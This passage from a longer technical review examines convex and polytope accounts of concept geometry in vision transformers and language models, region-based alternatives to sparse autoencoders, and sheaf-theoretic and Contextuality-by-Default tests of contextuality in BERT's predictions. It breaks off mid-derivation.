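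Fel and colleagues also prove that a layer can reach every point of the Minkowski sum, apart from its boundary, if each head can produce every possible set of attention weights. DINOv2, the vision transformer they studied, doesn't meet this condition. It represents each image as 261 tokens, so choosing the weights freely would take 260 independent numbers, but a query has only 64. The outputs might still fill the region, but for this model the proof guarantees only that they stay inside it.

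### What could turn out to be false

If we replaced a transformer's trained matrices with random numbers, the softmax weights would still be positive and add up to 1. Each head's output would still lie in the convex hull of its value vectors, and the sum over heads would lie in the Minkowski sum of those hulls. The derivation therefore applies to every attention layer and can't show what training has done.

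Convex mixing also leaves out much of the network. An activation in the residual stream includes the token's earlier vector and the output of the feedforward layers, neither of which is a convex mixture of the current layer's value vectors. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation layers don't fit exactly either, because they rescale each vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself.

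The hypothesis goes beyond the derivation, and becomes testable, by requiring the same archetypes, in the same groups, for all inputs. In attention, the corners are the value vectors of the tokens in the input, so "pond the bank" and "loan the bank" give different triangles. Nothing in the softmax makes the corners for one text recur in another, so if a trained model reuses the same archetypes across texts, that is an empirical finding about the model. The number of archetypes must also be small for the hypothesis to be testable, because any finite set of activations with 768 numbers each, as in DINOv2, fits inside some polytope with 769 corners.

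One could test this by finding landmarks for each head's output on half of the images and using them to reconstruct the outputs on the other half. The reconstruction should be more accurate in the trained network than in one with random weights. Fel and colleagues predict that archetypes should form a separate block for each head and that the heads' contributions should add together, and they leave both predictions for later work.

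### The evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues began with a sparse autoencoder that had 32,000 dictionary entries and used about 8 of them per token. Some results didn't fit the picture of many nearly independent directions. Some pairs of entries, such as those for white and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. Within an image, activations varied smoothly from patch to patch, even after the researchers removed position information. This suggested that tokens interpolate between landmarks, and three measurements on the last layer seemed to support the idea.

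**Paths between tokens.** A straight line between two activations soon moved away from all real activations. Paths through a graph that links each activation to its nearest neighbours stayed close, but this was almost guaranteed because each step ends at a real activation. The straight-line result is a problem for the hypothesis because a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex. If the activations filled such a sum, every point on the line would be a possible activation. Fel and colleagues reply in effect that different inputs use different groups of archetypes, which leaves gaps between the regions. That would explain the result, but so would almost any curved or clustered arrangement. The measurement also can't distinguish an impossible activation from one missing from the sample.

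Archetypal analysis, a method from 1994, describes each data point as a convex mixture of a few archetypes, which must be mixtures of data points. With 10 archetypes per image, it reconstructed the tokens at least as accurately as the sparse autoencoder. Archetypal analysis has an advantage in this comparison because it fits new archetypes to every image, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all of ImageNet.

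A better comparison would be principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the flat subspace closest to the data. Ten archetypes span at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components, fitted to the same image, always reconstructs it at least as well. Fel and colleagues found that a few components capture most of the variation within an image, so the low error may be due mainly to low dimension. If archetypal analysis came close to PCA despite its stricter constraints, that would be evidence for convex mixing, but only for a single mixture, and the hypothesis is about sums of several.

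After sorting the archetypes into clusters, the researchers saw blocks of archetypes that tended to be active together, as one would expect if archetypes came in groups. Sorting tends to bring out blocks in any data with some correlation, so the pattern needs to be checked against a shuffled control. The researchers found no block structure in the autoencoder's dictionary.

Fel and colleagues call all of this preliminary and say that several other geometries could produce the same patterns. DINOv2 may also be a special case, because its training compares images and patches with two sets of 128,000 prototypes, which they say favours mixtures of landmarks.

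### Steering towards a landmark

If the hypothesis is right, steering should have a natural limit. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of a direction, with no built-in stopping point. Landmark steering moves the activation towards a point, and the effect should be greatest when the activation reaches it. Fel and colleagues suggest that this limit could explain why the benefits of steering level off or reverse when researchers steer too strongly.

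In the example, the token at (2.3, 1.9) is mostly a brown rabbit. Moving its animal part all the way to "fox" gives (5, 0) + (0.5, 1.5) = (5.5, 1.5), which is on the edge of the pentagon. Adding the direction from "rabbit" to "fox", (4, 0), twice gives (10.3, 1.9), far outside it. But the linear account can also explain why strong steering fails, since adding any very large vector moves an activation away from those the later layers received in training. The landmark account would gain support if steering worked best at the stopping point measured in advance from the landmark's position.

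Landmark steering also requires knowing which part of the activation to move. Moving the whole token to the "fox" vector, (5, 0), would delete its colour and leave the pentagon. And the parts can't be read off the total. A white rabbit is at (3, 3), but so is a brown animal halfway between a fox and a cat:

(2, 3) + (1, 0) = (3, 3) and (0, 1) + 0.5 × (5, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 4) = (3, 3)

In this example we know the triangle and the segment, but Fel and colleagues show that even these can't be recovered in general from one layer's activations. A rectangle, for instance, is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, but splitting the horizontal segment into two shorter ones, in any proportion, gives the same rectangle. In their general proof, they wrongly assume that every way of dividing up the region's outline is valid, when a triangle can be split only into smaller triangles of the same shape.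 The conclusion still holds, since any convex region is the sum of two half-size copies of itself.

They recommend also using the attention weights and earlier activations, which record how the network built the sum. This works well for the attention layer itself, because the heads' contributions are available separately before the layer adds them.

### Polytopes for categories of words

Park, Choe and colleagues describe the best-known polytopes in language models in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025). They estimate a vector for each concept, such as "mammal" or "bird", from the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens. They represent a category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} as the convex hull of its members' vectors. If the model can give the members any combination of probabilities, the hull of k members is a simplex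 with k corners, such as a triangle for three members or a tetrahedron for four.

They also prove that hierarchy appears as right angles. For example, the vector for "animal" should be at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal", once the space is rescaled so that the token vectors spread equally in all directions. They checked this on more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

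The scoring vectors are the same in every context, so these polytopes describe fixed word meanings and wouldn't distinguish the two senses of "bank". The measurements also face a serious objection. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found the same simplices and right angles with five nonsense categories, each made up of roughly 100 unrelated things, and again when they replaced the trained token vectors with random ones. "Joy" and "sadness" were also at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

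A small calculation shows why. Suppose three tokens have vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let a group's vector be the average of its members' vectors. Put all three tokens in one group and only the first in a subgroup. The group's vector is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the difference between the subgroup and the group is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Their dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so they are perpendicular whatever the tokens mean. Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so the angles are only approximately 90°, but the approximation is close in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. The simplices are also unsurprising, because four points in so many dimensions almost never lie in one plane.

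The objection doesn't apply to distances that reflect how closely concepts or languages are related. Random vectors wouldn't produce these distances, so they are more informative than the shapes. Choe and colleagues report that the cosines between concept vectors reflect how far apart the concepts are in WordNet, and they compare this with shuffled vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) finds triangles and tetrahedra for groups of related languages in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B, and also reports that more similar languages are closer together.

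Even so, they may not require a theory of convex concepts. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* cites work showing that training a network to classify pushes its categories towards the corners of a simplex, and that next-token prediction has a similar effect. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) gives an even simpler source in its title, word co-occurrence.

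### Regions in place of dictionary features

Some researchers have built regions into the tools they use to analyse activations. The sparse autoencoder that Fel and colleagues used, a 2025 design, keeps every dictionary entry inside the convex hull of real activations, which makes the entries more consistent between training runs. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, go further and replace the dictionary with a mixture of factor analysers, or MFA. It divides activation space into regions and describes an activation x as

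x ≈ μ + Wz

where μ is the centre of the region, the columns of W are ten directions along which activations in that region vary most, and z gives the position along them. They trained versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

This suits context-dependent meaning quite well. One region in Llama contains occurrences of the token "National", and directions within it separate references to historic registers, sports leagues and political committees. The region's centre identifies the word, and each occurrence's offset from that centre reflects its context. Other regions cover broad topics, such as film genres.

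To test whether the model uses such information, Shafran and colleagues ran a benchmark in which a method must find the part of an activation that carries a particular fact, such as the continent a place is in. The score is the percentage of cases in which intervening on that part changes the model's answer as intended. In the last task, the fact is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. These are the results for Llama:

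| Fact | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | Best supervised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA clearly beats the sparse autoencoder, but partly because the researchers fitted it to the benchmark's training data, while the autoencoder was a public one trained on general text. The regions also seem to matter less than the method's name suggests. A single factor model of the whole space, without regions, did just as well as MFA on the three geographical facts. It did much worse on answer position, at 34.8%, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that regions are necessary. But PCA has no regions either and scored 74.3%, so the single model may have done badly because it had too few dimensions.

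The parts of an MFA description also seem easier to interpret. Weighted by size, 96% of the description was interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. However, the standards differed. An autoencoder feature counted as interpretable if a language model judged its published description relevant to the text, while an offset counted if students saw a shared theme among the nearest activations. Each method was tested on only 50 activations.

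Shafran and colleagues also came close to testing landmark steering. In Gemma, they either moved an activation part of the way towards a region's centre or added a multiple of the centre to the activation. A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and relevance to the concept, on a combined scale from 0 to 2. Moving towards the centre scored 0.24, and adding a multiple of it scored 0.124. For autoencoder features, adding scored slightly higher, at 0.195 against 0.177.

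This fits the idea that a region's centre is a place and an autoencoder feature is a direction. But every centre includes the average of all activations, so adding one also adds a large vector that has nothing to do with the concept. Subtracting that average first would make the comparison fairer. The experiment also doesn't show whether steering saturates, because the researchers kept only the best strength for each region and never moved more than 80% of the way to the centre. The centres are averages, like Gärdenfors's prototypes, whereas the landmarks in the Minkowski hypothesis are corners.

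In the main steering test, MFA's median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except in one layer. Telling the model in the prompt what to write about worked better than either method.

MFA can't test whether concepts are convex, because it assumes that every region has the shape of a bell curve, which is convex. But a larger concept can cover several regions, which together could have any shape. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and separate regions for happiness and surprise belong to a wider neighbourhood of emotions. One could check whether that neighbourhood is convex by applying the Euclidean convexity test to points between the centres for happiness and surprise and seeing whether the model still writes about emotions.

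## When local probabilities have no joint explanation

Sheaves describe whether separate pieces of information fit together, whereas conceptual spaces and polytopes describe where a meaning lies. *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (Abramsky and Brandenburger, 2011) extended the sheaf idea from single assignments to probabilities in quantum physics. Other researchers later applied its definitions to language.

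### Observables, contexts and outcomes

A measurement scenario has three ingredients:

- observables, which are the questions one can put to a system
- contexts, which are the sets of observables one can measure together
- outcomes, which are the possible answers.

"Context" here means a set of questions, not the text around a word. A language experiment might use pronouns as the observables, their possible referents as the outcomes, and sentences that each contain two of the pronouns as the contexts.

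An empirical model, or empirical table, gives the probability of every combination of outcomes in each context. In the standard physics example, Alice measures either a or a′ on one particle, and Bob measures either b or b′ on another. Nobody can measure a and a′ together, or b and b′. Abramsky and Brandenburger give this table, in which the first digit is Alice's outcome:

| Context | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | Correlation |
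|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a′, b | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| a, b′ | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| a′, b′ | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | −1/2 |

The correlation is the probability that the outcomes match minus the probability that they differ.

Restricting a distribution to some of its observables means summing over the outcomes of the others, which gives a marginal distribution. In the first row, a is 0 with probability 1/2 + 0 = 1/2, and in the third row, it is 0 with probability 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. The table is called non-signalling because the marginals agree wherever two contexts share an observable, so Alice can't tell from her own results what Bob chose to measure.

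A global section would be one probability distribution over all 16 ways of assigning 0 or 1 to a, a′, b and b′, with the four rows as its marginals. The table is contextual if no such distribution exists. If one did exist, each pair of particles could have four outcomes fixed in advance, and measuring would reveal two of them.

Definite assignments form a sheaf, but probability distributions form only a presheaf, which has restriction maps but doesn't guarantee gluing. Local distributions can therefore agree on every overlap and still have no global section.

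### Why the Bell table has no global section

Suppose that a global section existed. The assignments with a = 0 and b = 0 would have a total probability of 1/2. Each of these assignments must also have at least one of the following properties:

- a′ = 1, with b = 0, which has probability 1/8
- b′ = 1, with a = 0, which has probability 1/8
- a′ = 0 and b′ = 0, which has probability 1/8.

Together these account for at most 3/8, which is less than 1/2, so the global section can't exist.

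The CHSH inequality, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, leads to the same conclusion. Write the outcomes as +1 and −1, and suppose that all four observables have fixed values. Then:

ab + a′b + ab′ − a′b′ = b(a + a′) + b′(a − a′)

One bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is always 2 or −2. The average over any mix of such assignments can't exceed 2, but the table gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2.5.

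Quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83. An imaginary device called a PR box reaches 4, the largest conceivable value. Its outcomes always match in three contexts and always differ in the fourth. A PR box is non-signalling, but no quantum system behaves like one.

### Three observables are enough

Take three observables with outcomes 0 and 1, measured two at a time. X₁ always equals X₂, X₂ always equals X₃, and X₃ always differs from X₁. Each requirement is easy to meet. Up to swapping 0 and 1, there are only four ways to assign values to all three:

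| Assignment | X₁ = X₂ | X₂ = X₃ | X₃ ≠ X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Yes | Yes | No |
| X₁ is the odd one out | No | Yes | Yes |
| X₂ is the odd one out | No | No | No |
| X₃ is the odd one out | Yes | No | Yes |

No row meets all three requirements, so giving each context's two allowed combinations probability 1/2 produces a contextual probability table. The table is also non-signalling, because every observable is 0 half the time in both of its contexts. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on X₂ gives the table for the earlier text with three pronouns, where every pair must differ.

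*Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2024) calls this table a "PR prism" and uses it as the pattern for its language experiments. Ideal quantum measurements can't produce the table, because if each pair of three such measurements can be made together, all three can.

The PR prism is more strongly contextual than the Bell table because no assignment fits it. In the Bell table, the conflict depends on the exact probabilities and disappears if we record only which outcomes are possible. Abramsky and Brandenburger also describe an intermediate case, due to Hardy, in which a = 0 and b = 0 can occur together. An assignment with both would also need a′ = 1 and b′ = 1, which can't occur together.

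They also prove that a table is non-signalling exactly when it has a global section that may include negative probabilities. For the PR prism, one such section gives probability 1/2 to each row of the table above except "X₂ is the odd one out", which gets −1/2. X₁ and X₂ then match with probability 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and the probabilities in the other two contexts are also correct, so no measurable probability is negative.

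### How much of a table is contextual

The contextual fraction, CF, measures how much of a table has no joint explanation. It is the smallest λ for which the table e is a mixture

e = (1 − λ) e_NC + λ e′

where e_NC is noncontextual and e′ can be any table. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a computer can find it by linear programming.

The Bell table is a mixture of 75% a noncontextual table with a CHSH value of 2 and 25% a PR box with a value of 4, so its own value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. A smaller contextual share couldn't reach 2.5, because noncontextual tables can't exceed 2 and no table can exceed 4. The contextual fraction is therefore 0.25, compared with 1 for the PR prism.

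### Why signalling breaks the measure

In a signalling table, an observable has different marginals in different contexts. Suppose people read "bank" near "pond" or near "loan", and choose the riverside sense with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A noncontextual table must give "bank" the same distribution in both contexts. It can therefore account for a probability of at most 0.1 for each sense, which leaves a contextual fraction of 0.8. The neighbouring word's effect on the reading is enough to explain these numbers.

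The earlier "bank" example had a joint explanation because the neighbouring word was a random variable in the joint distribution. Here the experimenter picks the neighbouring word, and it labels the context. So the same dependence on surrounding words can count as signalling or as ordinary correlation, depending on how one sets up the scenario.

In physics, distance or shielding gives a reason to expect almost no signalling. *Corrected Bell and Noncontextuality Inequalities for Realistic Experiments* (Vallée, Emeriau and colleagues, 2023) discusses a photon experiment with signalling of about 0.001 and a contextual fraction of 0.89. There is no such reason in language, where interpreting one word can restrict the meaning of another. *On the Quantum-like Contextuality of Ambiguous Phrases* (Wang, Sadrzadeh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "the coach laps", in which reading "coach"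 as a bus rules out the drinking sense of "lap" because buses can't drink.

The signalling fraction, SF, is defined like the contextual fraction, except that the first part of the mixture only has to be non-signalling. A correction then counts a table as contextual only if

CF > 2|M| · SF

where |M| is the number of contexts. In the "bank" example, SF is also 0.8 and there are two contexts, so CF would have to exceed 3.2, which is impossible. With three contexts, no table can pass unless SF is below 1/6.

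This approach treats signalling as a disturbance and bounds how much it could have changed CF. Vallée and colleagues prove that if no context's distribution moves by more than ε in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), CF changes by at most |M|ε. *Developments in Sheaf-Theoretic Models of Natural Language Ambiguities* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2024) explains the factor |M| by noting that every context can shift independently, and attributes a further factor of 2 to total variation.

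The test is stricter than it needs to be. If a table's non-signalling part were noncontextual, the table's noncontextual fraction would be at least 1 − SF, so CF couldn't exceed SF. Any CF above SF is therefore enough to show that the non-signalling part is contextual. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss contextual cases.

### Contextuality-by-Default

Ehtibar Dzhafarov and Janne Kujala take a different approach, called Contextuality-by-Default. They treat an observable measured in two contexts as two random variables, and calculate the highest probability with which the two could agree. For "bank", the two variables can both be riverside with probability at most 0.1 and both financial with probability at most 0.1, so they can agree with probability at most 0.2. A system is contextual if no joint distribution over all the variables makes every such pair agree as often as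 its own marginals allow. "Bank" alone is not contextual, because a joint distribution can reach 0.2. Without signalling, each pair's marginals allow it to agree all the time, so the definition reduces to the usual one.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Extended Noncontextuality* (2014) explains that the theory avoids calling every signalling system contextual because that would be a "special, trivial kind of contextuality". *On Contextuality in Behavioral Data* (2015) interprets a change in an observable's distribution as a direct influence of the context, and the theory looks for something beyond that influence.

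There is a simple formula for cyclic systems, in which each context has two observables and each observable is in two contexts. With n observables and outcomes written as +1 and −1, the system is contextual if

CNT₁ = s_odd − Δ − (n − 2) > 0

The term s_odd is the largest sum the correlations can have after the signs of an odd number of them are flipped. Δ, the total direct influence, is the sum over all observables of the absolute difference between an observable's averages in its two contexts. For the Bell table, s_odd is 2.5, Δ is 0 and n − 2 is 2, so CNT₁ is 0.5. For the PR prism, CNT₁ is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. According to *Contextuality-by-Default* (2015), the formula began as a conjecture, which its proponents later proved.

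### When the two tests disagree

Lo and colleagues study versions of the PR prism in which the same combinations are possible but no longer equally likely. In the context {X₁, X₂}, both are 0 with probability (1 + ε₁)/2 and both are 1 otherwise. The number ε₂ does the same for {X₂, X₃}. In the last context, X₃ is 0 and X₁ is 1 with probability (1 + ε₃)/2, and the values are reversed otherwise. The contextual fraction of all these tables is 1. The other quantities are:

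SF = the largest of |ε₁|, |ε₂| and |ε₃|

Δ = |ε₁ − ε₂| + |ε₂ − ε₃| + |ε₃ + ε₁|

The sheaf test requires SF to be below 1/6, and Contextuality-by-Default requires Δ to be below 2. Four examples show how the verdicts compare:

| ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ | SF | Sheaf test | Δ | Contextuality-by-Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | Contextual | 0.2 | Contextual |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | Not established | 1.0 | Contextual |
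| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | Not established | 1.8 | Contextual |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | Not established | 3.0 | Not contextual |

With ε = 0.9 throughout, X₁ is 0 with probability 0.95 when measured with X₂, but only 0.05 when measured with X₃. This is a large direct influence, yet Contextuality-by-Default still finds contextuality beyond it. The marginals of X₂ and X₃ don't change between contexts, so the two copies of each should always agree. The two copies of X₁ should agree with probability 0.1. But the first copy of X₁ equals X₂, which equals X₃, which differs from the second copy, so the copies of X₁ can never agree. The system counts as contextual solely because of this 0.1 gap between the expected and possible agreement.

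Every three-observable table of this kind that passes the sheaf test also passes Contextuality-by-Default, because Δ is at most 6 · SF. This depends on the sheaf test's strict threshold. If the test required only that CF exceed SF, all four examples would pass it, including the one that fails Contextuality-by-Default.

Physicists face the same problem on a smaller scale. Vallée and colleagues compare three ways of allowing for imperfections in an experiment with five observables. A classical explanation could account for a contextual fraction of up to 0.041 in the original analysis, 0.072 in their own and 0.234 under Contextuality-by-Default.

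### Does the word mean the same thing outside physics?

Both corrections use visible signalling to bound hidden influence. This is risky because hidden influences can cancel out. For example, a machine could detect which two observables are about to be measured, then use the table with ε = 1 throughout on half of its runs and the table with ε = −1 on the other half. The context would completely determine the value of X₁ on every run, but the average over many runs would be the perfect PR prism, with no visible signalling.

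In a physics experiment, separating the devices can rule out such a machine. Vallée and colleagues call it "a strong assumption" that the hidden dependence equals the observed signalling, and they leave the experimenter to justify a limit.

Defenders of the extended definition reply that some signalling is unavoidable in real data. *Contextuality and Noncontextuality Measures and Generalized Bell Inequalities for Cyclic Systems* (2019) argues that a sufficiently small disturbance shouldn't make a contextual system noncontextual. For language, *A Quantum-Inspired Analysis of Human Disambiguation Processes* (2024) gives the intuition that a signalling system is contextual if its signalling is too small to allow a classical explanation.

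A more ambitious defence comes from Dzhafarov and Kujala (2023), in *Contextuality with disturbance and without*. They show how to convert any signalling system into a non-signalling one:

1. Treat each observable in each context as a separate observable.
2. Keep the original contexts and their probabilities.
3. Add new contexts that pair up the copies of each original observable, and let the copies agree as often as their marginals allow.

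The new system is contextual in the traditional sense exactly when the original was contextual in the extended sense. With ε = 0.9, the PR prism becomes a cycle of six observables with s_odd = 4.2, which exceeds the classical bound of 4 by the same 0.2 as before. Dzhafarov and Kujala conclude that any substantive requirement that holds for traditional contextuality must also hold for the extended kind, because the two are reformulations of each other. But the probabilities in the added contexts come from the theory, not from measurement, so the conversion can't show that they describe anything real.

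The sceptics' main result is a theorem. Tezzin, Wolfe and colleagues (2022), in *Contextuality analysis of disturbing data cannot preserve core Kochen–Specker principles*, start from four principles that traditional contextuality satisfies:

- A system whose outcomes are all certain is noncontextual.
- Discarding information can't create contextuality.
- Computing new observables from the outcomes can't create it either.
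- Two independent noncontextual systems are still noncontextual when considered together.

No definition covering signalling data can keep all four principles and agree with the traditional definition where there is no signalling. The proof builds a contextual table out of harmless parts: a fair coin, a biased coin that lands heads about 85% of the time, and a switch that is on in three contexts and off in the fourth. When the switch is on, a new outcome matches the fair coin if the biased coin lands heads and differs from it if the biased coin lands tails. When the switch is off, this rule is reversed. The new outcome therefore matches the fair coin about 85% of the time in three contexts and 15% of the time in the fourth. After some relabelling, this is a non-signalling table with a CHSH value of 2.83, the quantum maximum, even though each step in building it followed one of the principles.

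The two results are compatible because the conversion doesn't preserve the steps in the coin example. The computed outcome is 0 half the time in every context, so if one converts the finished table, the copies of that outcome must always agree. If one converts the coins and the switch first and computes the outcome afterwards, the copies often disagree because the switch has changed. Dzhafarov and Kujala's equivalence therefore holds for each system on its own, but not for the relations between systems that three of the four principles describe. *On Principles and Representations for Extended Contextuality* (2024) also discusses their argument and examines whether an extended definition keeps the essential properties of the traditional one.

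Tezzin and colleagues recommend considering what causes the signalling. This is good advice for language models, where we know the cause. A transformer runs on an ordinary computer and reads the whole prompt before it answers, so it can behave like the machine that has information about which observables someone will measure. A contextual table from its outputs would show that its answers don't come from one fixed set of values shared by all the prompts. It wouldn't show that anything quantum happens inside the model, or that a quantum computer would handle the task better.

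## Searching for quantum-like contextuality in language models

Before anyone looked for contextuality in language models, Samson Abramsky and Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh (2014) used sheaves to resolve references across sentences. Each sentence is a local piece, with its own list of people and things and some facts about them. In "A farmer owns a donkey. It is grey", the first sentence introduces a farmer and a donkey, and the second introduces "it", which is grey and not a person. Resolving the pronoun means choosing which entry in the first list "it" stands for. If the facts are compatible under that choice, they glue into one description, in this case of a farmer who owns a grey donkey. If the farmer also owns a cart, "it" could be the donkey or the cart. Both choices glue, so one needs probabilities to rank them.

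Sheaves could also help check whether many claims are logically consistent with each other. In *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024) had ChatGPT rate the consistency of pairs of claims from 0 to 10, but only outlined how a sheaf would combine such ratings for a whole body of law.

### Ambiguous phrases

Wang and colleagues looked for cases where the readings of ambiguous phrases fail to glue. One example uses two verbs and two nouns, and these combinations seem possible:

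| Phrase | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| tap pitcher | touch a jug, touch a baseball player, bug a baseball player |
| tap cabinet | touch furniture, bug the government |
| box pitcher | pack a jug, fight a baseball player |
| box cabinet | pack furniture, fight the government |

Suppose that "tap pitcher" means touching a player. If every word keeps its sense across the four phrases, "box" must mean fight, so "cabinet" must mean the government, so "tap" must mean bug, not touch, which is a contradiction. The example is contextual in the same way as Hardy's, because a possible reading of one phrase can't be extended to a consistent reading of all four. But the contradiction depends on "pitcher" having the same sense in two separate phrases, and nobody expects English words to keep the same sense in every phrase.

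The researchers judged for themselves which readings were possible. They then counted readings in two British corpora, of 100 million and 2 billion words, labelling the senses by hand. The corpora included figurative examples of putting cabinet members in boxes, but no examples of bugging a baseball player. The counts were signalling, and they were not contextual under Contextuality-by-Default.

Two other examples, "adopt" with "boxer" and "throw" with "pitcher", did pass that test. Here the two contexts are the two word orders. In "adopt boxer", 29/30 of the uses were literal and about a dog, and the rest were figurative and about a fighter. In "boxer adopts", 1/4 were literal and about a fighter, and the rest were figurative and about a dog. The senses therefore pair up in opposite ways, which gives the correlation term its maximum of 2. The direct influence, Δ, is 1.43 for "adopt" plus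 0.43 for "boxer", or 1.87, so the excess is 0.13.

That excess depends entirely on the rare figurative use of "adopt boxer", without which Δ would be exactly 2. Wang and colleagues estimate a more than 56% chance that a new sample from the same distributions would not be contextual. For "throw" and "pitcher", the excess is seven times as large and the chance is about 8%. Lo and colleagues describe a later study in which crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the readings, and 13 of 290 phrases were contextual by this definition.

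Lo and colleagues also adapted the Winograd schema, a test of common sense in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it's too small", "it" refers to the suitcase, but changing "small" to "large" makes it refer to the trophy. The original schema can't be contextual because its two versions share no observable. Their extension has two pronouns and two changeable words, which makes it a Bell scenario. They report a contextual fraction of 0.096 for a story about two animals.

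### The apple and the strawberry

In December 2024 Lo and colleagues moved from a few examples to tens of millions. They built short texts on the pattern of the PR prism, the table in which two pairs of observables always match and the third pair always differs. Each text starts with "There is an apple and a strawberry" and continues with one of three sentences:

1. The ___ is red and the same one is round.
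2. The ___ is round and the same one is sweet.
3. The ___ is sweet and the other one is red.

The adjectives are the observables and the nouns are the outcomes. No assignment of nouns to adjectives fits all three sentences. If the red one is the apple, the first two sentences imply that the round one and the sweet one are also the apple, but the third then implies that the red one is the strawberry.

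The researchers gave the three versions separately to BERT, which can predict a hidden word. They recorded the probabilities of "apple" and "strawberry" in the blank and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the rescaled probability of "apple" in the first sentence is 0.55, the table lists a probability of 0.55 that the red one and the round one are both the apple, and 0.45 that they are both the strawberry.

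They took 866,108 pairs of nouns from the Simple English Wikipedia, along with the five most common adjectives shared by each pair. Five adjectives give 60 ordered choices of three, so there were 51,966,480 instances. Of these, 77,118 (0.148%) were contextual under the sheaf test and 36,938,948 (71.1%) were contextual under Contextuality-by-Default.

In the notation used earlier for the PR prism, BERT's probability for the first noun is P = (1 + ε)/2. The sheaf test requires SF, the largest |ε|, to be below 1/6, so each noun must get between 5/12 and 7/12 of the probability, or about 42% to 58%, in all three sentences. Contextuality-by-Default requires Δ to be below 2. Here are four possible sets of answers:

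| Probability of "apple" in sentences 1, 2, 3 | SF | Sheaf test | Δ | Contextuality-by-Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | Pass | 0 | Pass |
| 0.55, 0.48, 0.52 | 0.10 | Pass | 0.36 | Pass |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | Fail | 1.80 | Pass |
| 0.90, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.80 | Fail | 3.60 | Fail |

In the third row, the model outputs "apple" 95% of the time regardless of the adjectives, and the instance still counts as contextual by default.

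### What BERT contributes

The conflict among the three sentences comes from the words "same" and "other", which the researchers wrote. BERT fills only one blank per sentence, and they build the table by assuming that the second half of the sentence follows the instruction given by "same" or "other". A model that couldn't distinguish the two words could produce an identical table. BERT's only contribution is how evenly it divides its probability between the two nouns.

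A coin flip would therefore be maximally contextual under both tests, as the first row shows. A model that has learned facts about the nouns, such as which fruit is round, will give one noun a higher probability, which tends to lower its score on the sheaf test. The noun pairs that pass include "railroad" and "railway", which are nearly interchangeable, and "memory" and "saint", with the adjectives "great", "important" and "certain".

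In most instances, the probabilities are far from evenly split between the two nouns. Lo and colleagues suggest that BERT often gives the same noun a high probability in all three sentences, which puts Δ close to 2. If the same noun is always the more probable one, a little algebra shows that Δ is twice the largest |ε|, unless the preference is weakest in the second sentence. Apart from that exception, Δ is below 2 and the instance passes as long as BERT never gives a noun a probability of 1. "Dwarf" and "bass", for example, pass with Δ = 1.979.

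Random numbers give a useful comparison. Suppose that each ε is an independent random number, spread evenly between −1 and 1. For a given ε₁, the share of possible values of ε₂ and ε₃ that pass Contextuality-by-Default is (3 − ε₁²)/4, which averages exactly 2/3. The share that pass the sheaf test is (1/6)³, or 0.46%. BERT's preferences aren't evenly spread, but its rates are not far from these:

| Source of the probabilities | Sheaf test | Contextuality-by-Default |
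|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.46% | 66.7% |
| BERT, all noun pairs | 0.148% | 71.1% |
| BERT, most similar 1% of noun pairs | 0.50% | 81.8% |

A more informative experiment would hide both nouns, as in "The ___ is red and the same one, the ___, is round". One could sample a noun for the first blank, insert it, and see what BERT predicts for the second. The correlations would then be measured and could differ from the PR prism. Repeating the test with "same" and "other" swapped would show whether BERT uses those words at all.

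### Embedding distance

Lo and colleagues wanted to know what makes an instance contextual, and derived a link with BERT's word vectors. BERT scores each noun by taking the dot product of its embedding vector, e, with the output vector at the blank, p, and adding a constant b for that noun. The softmax then gives:

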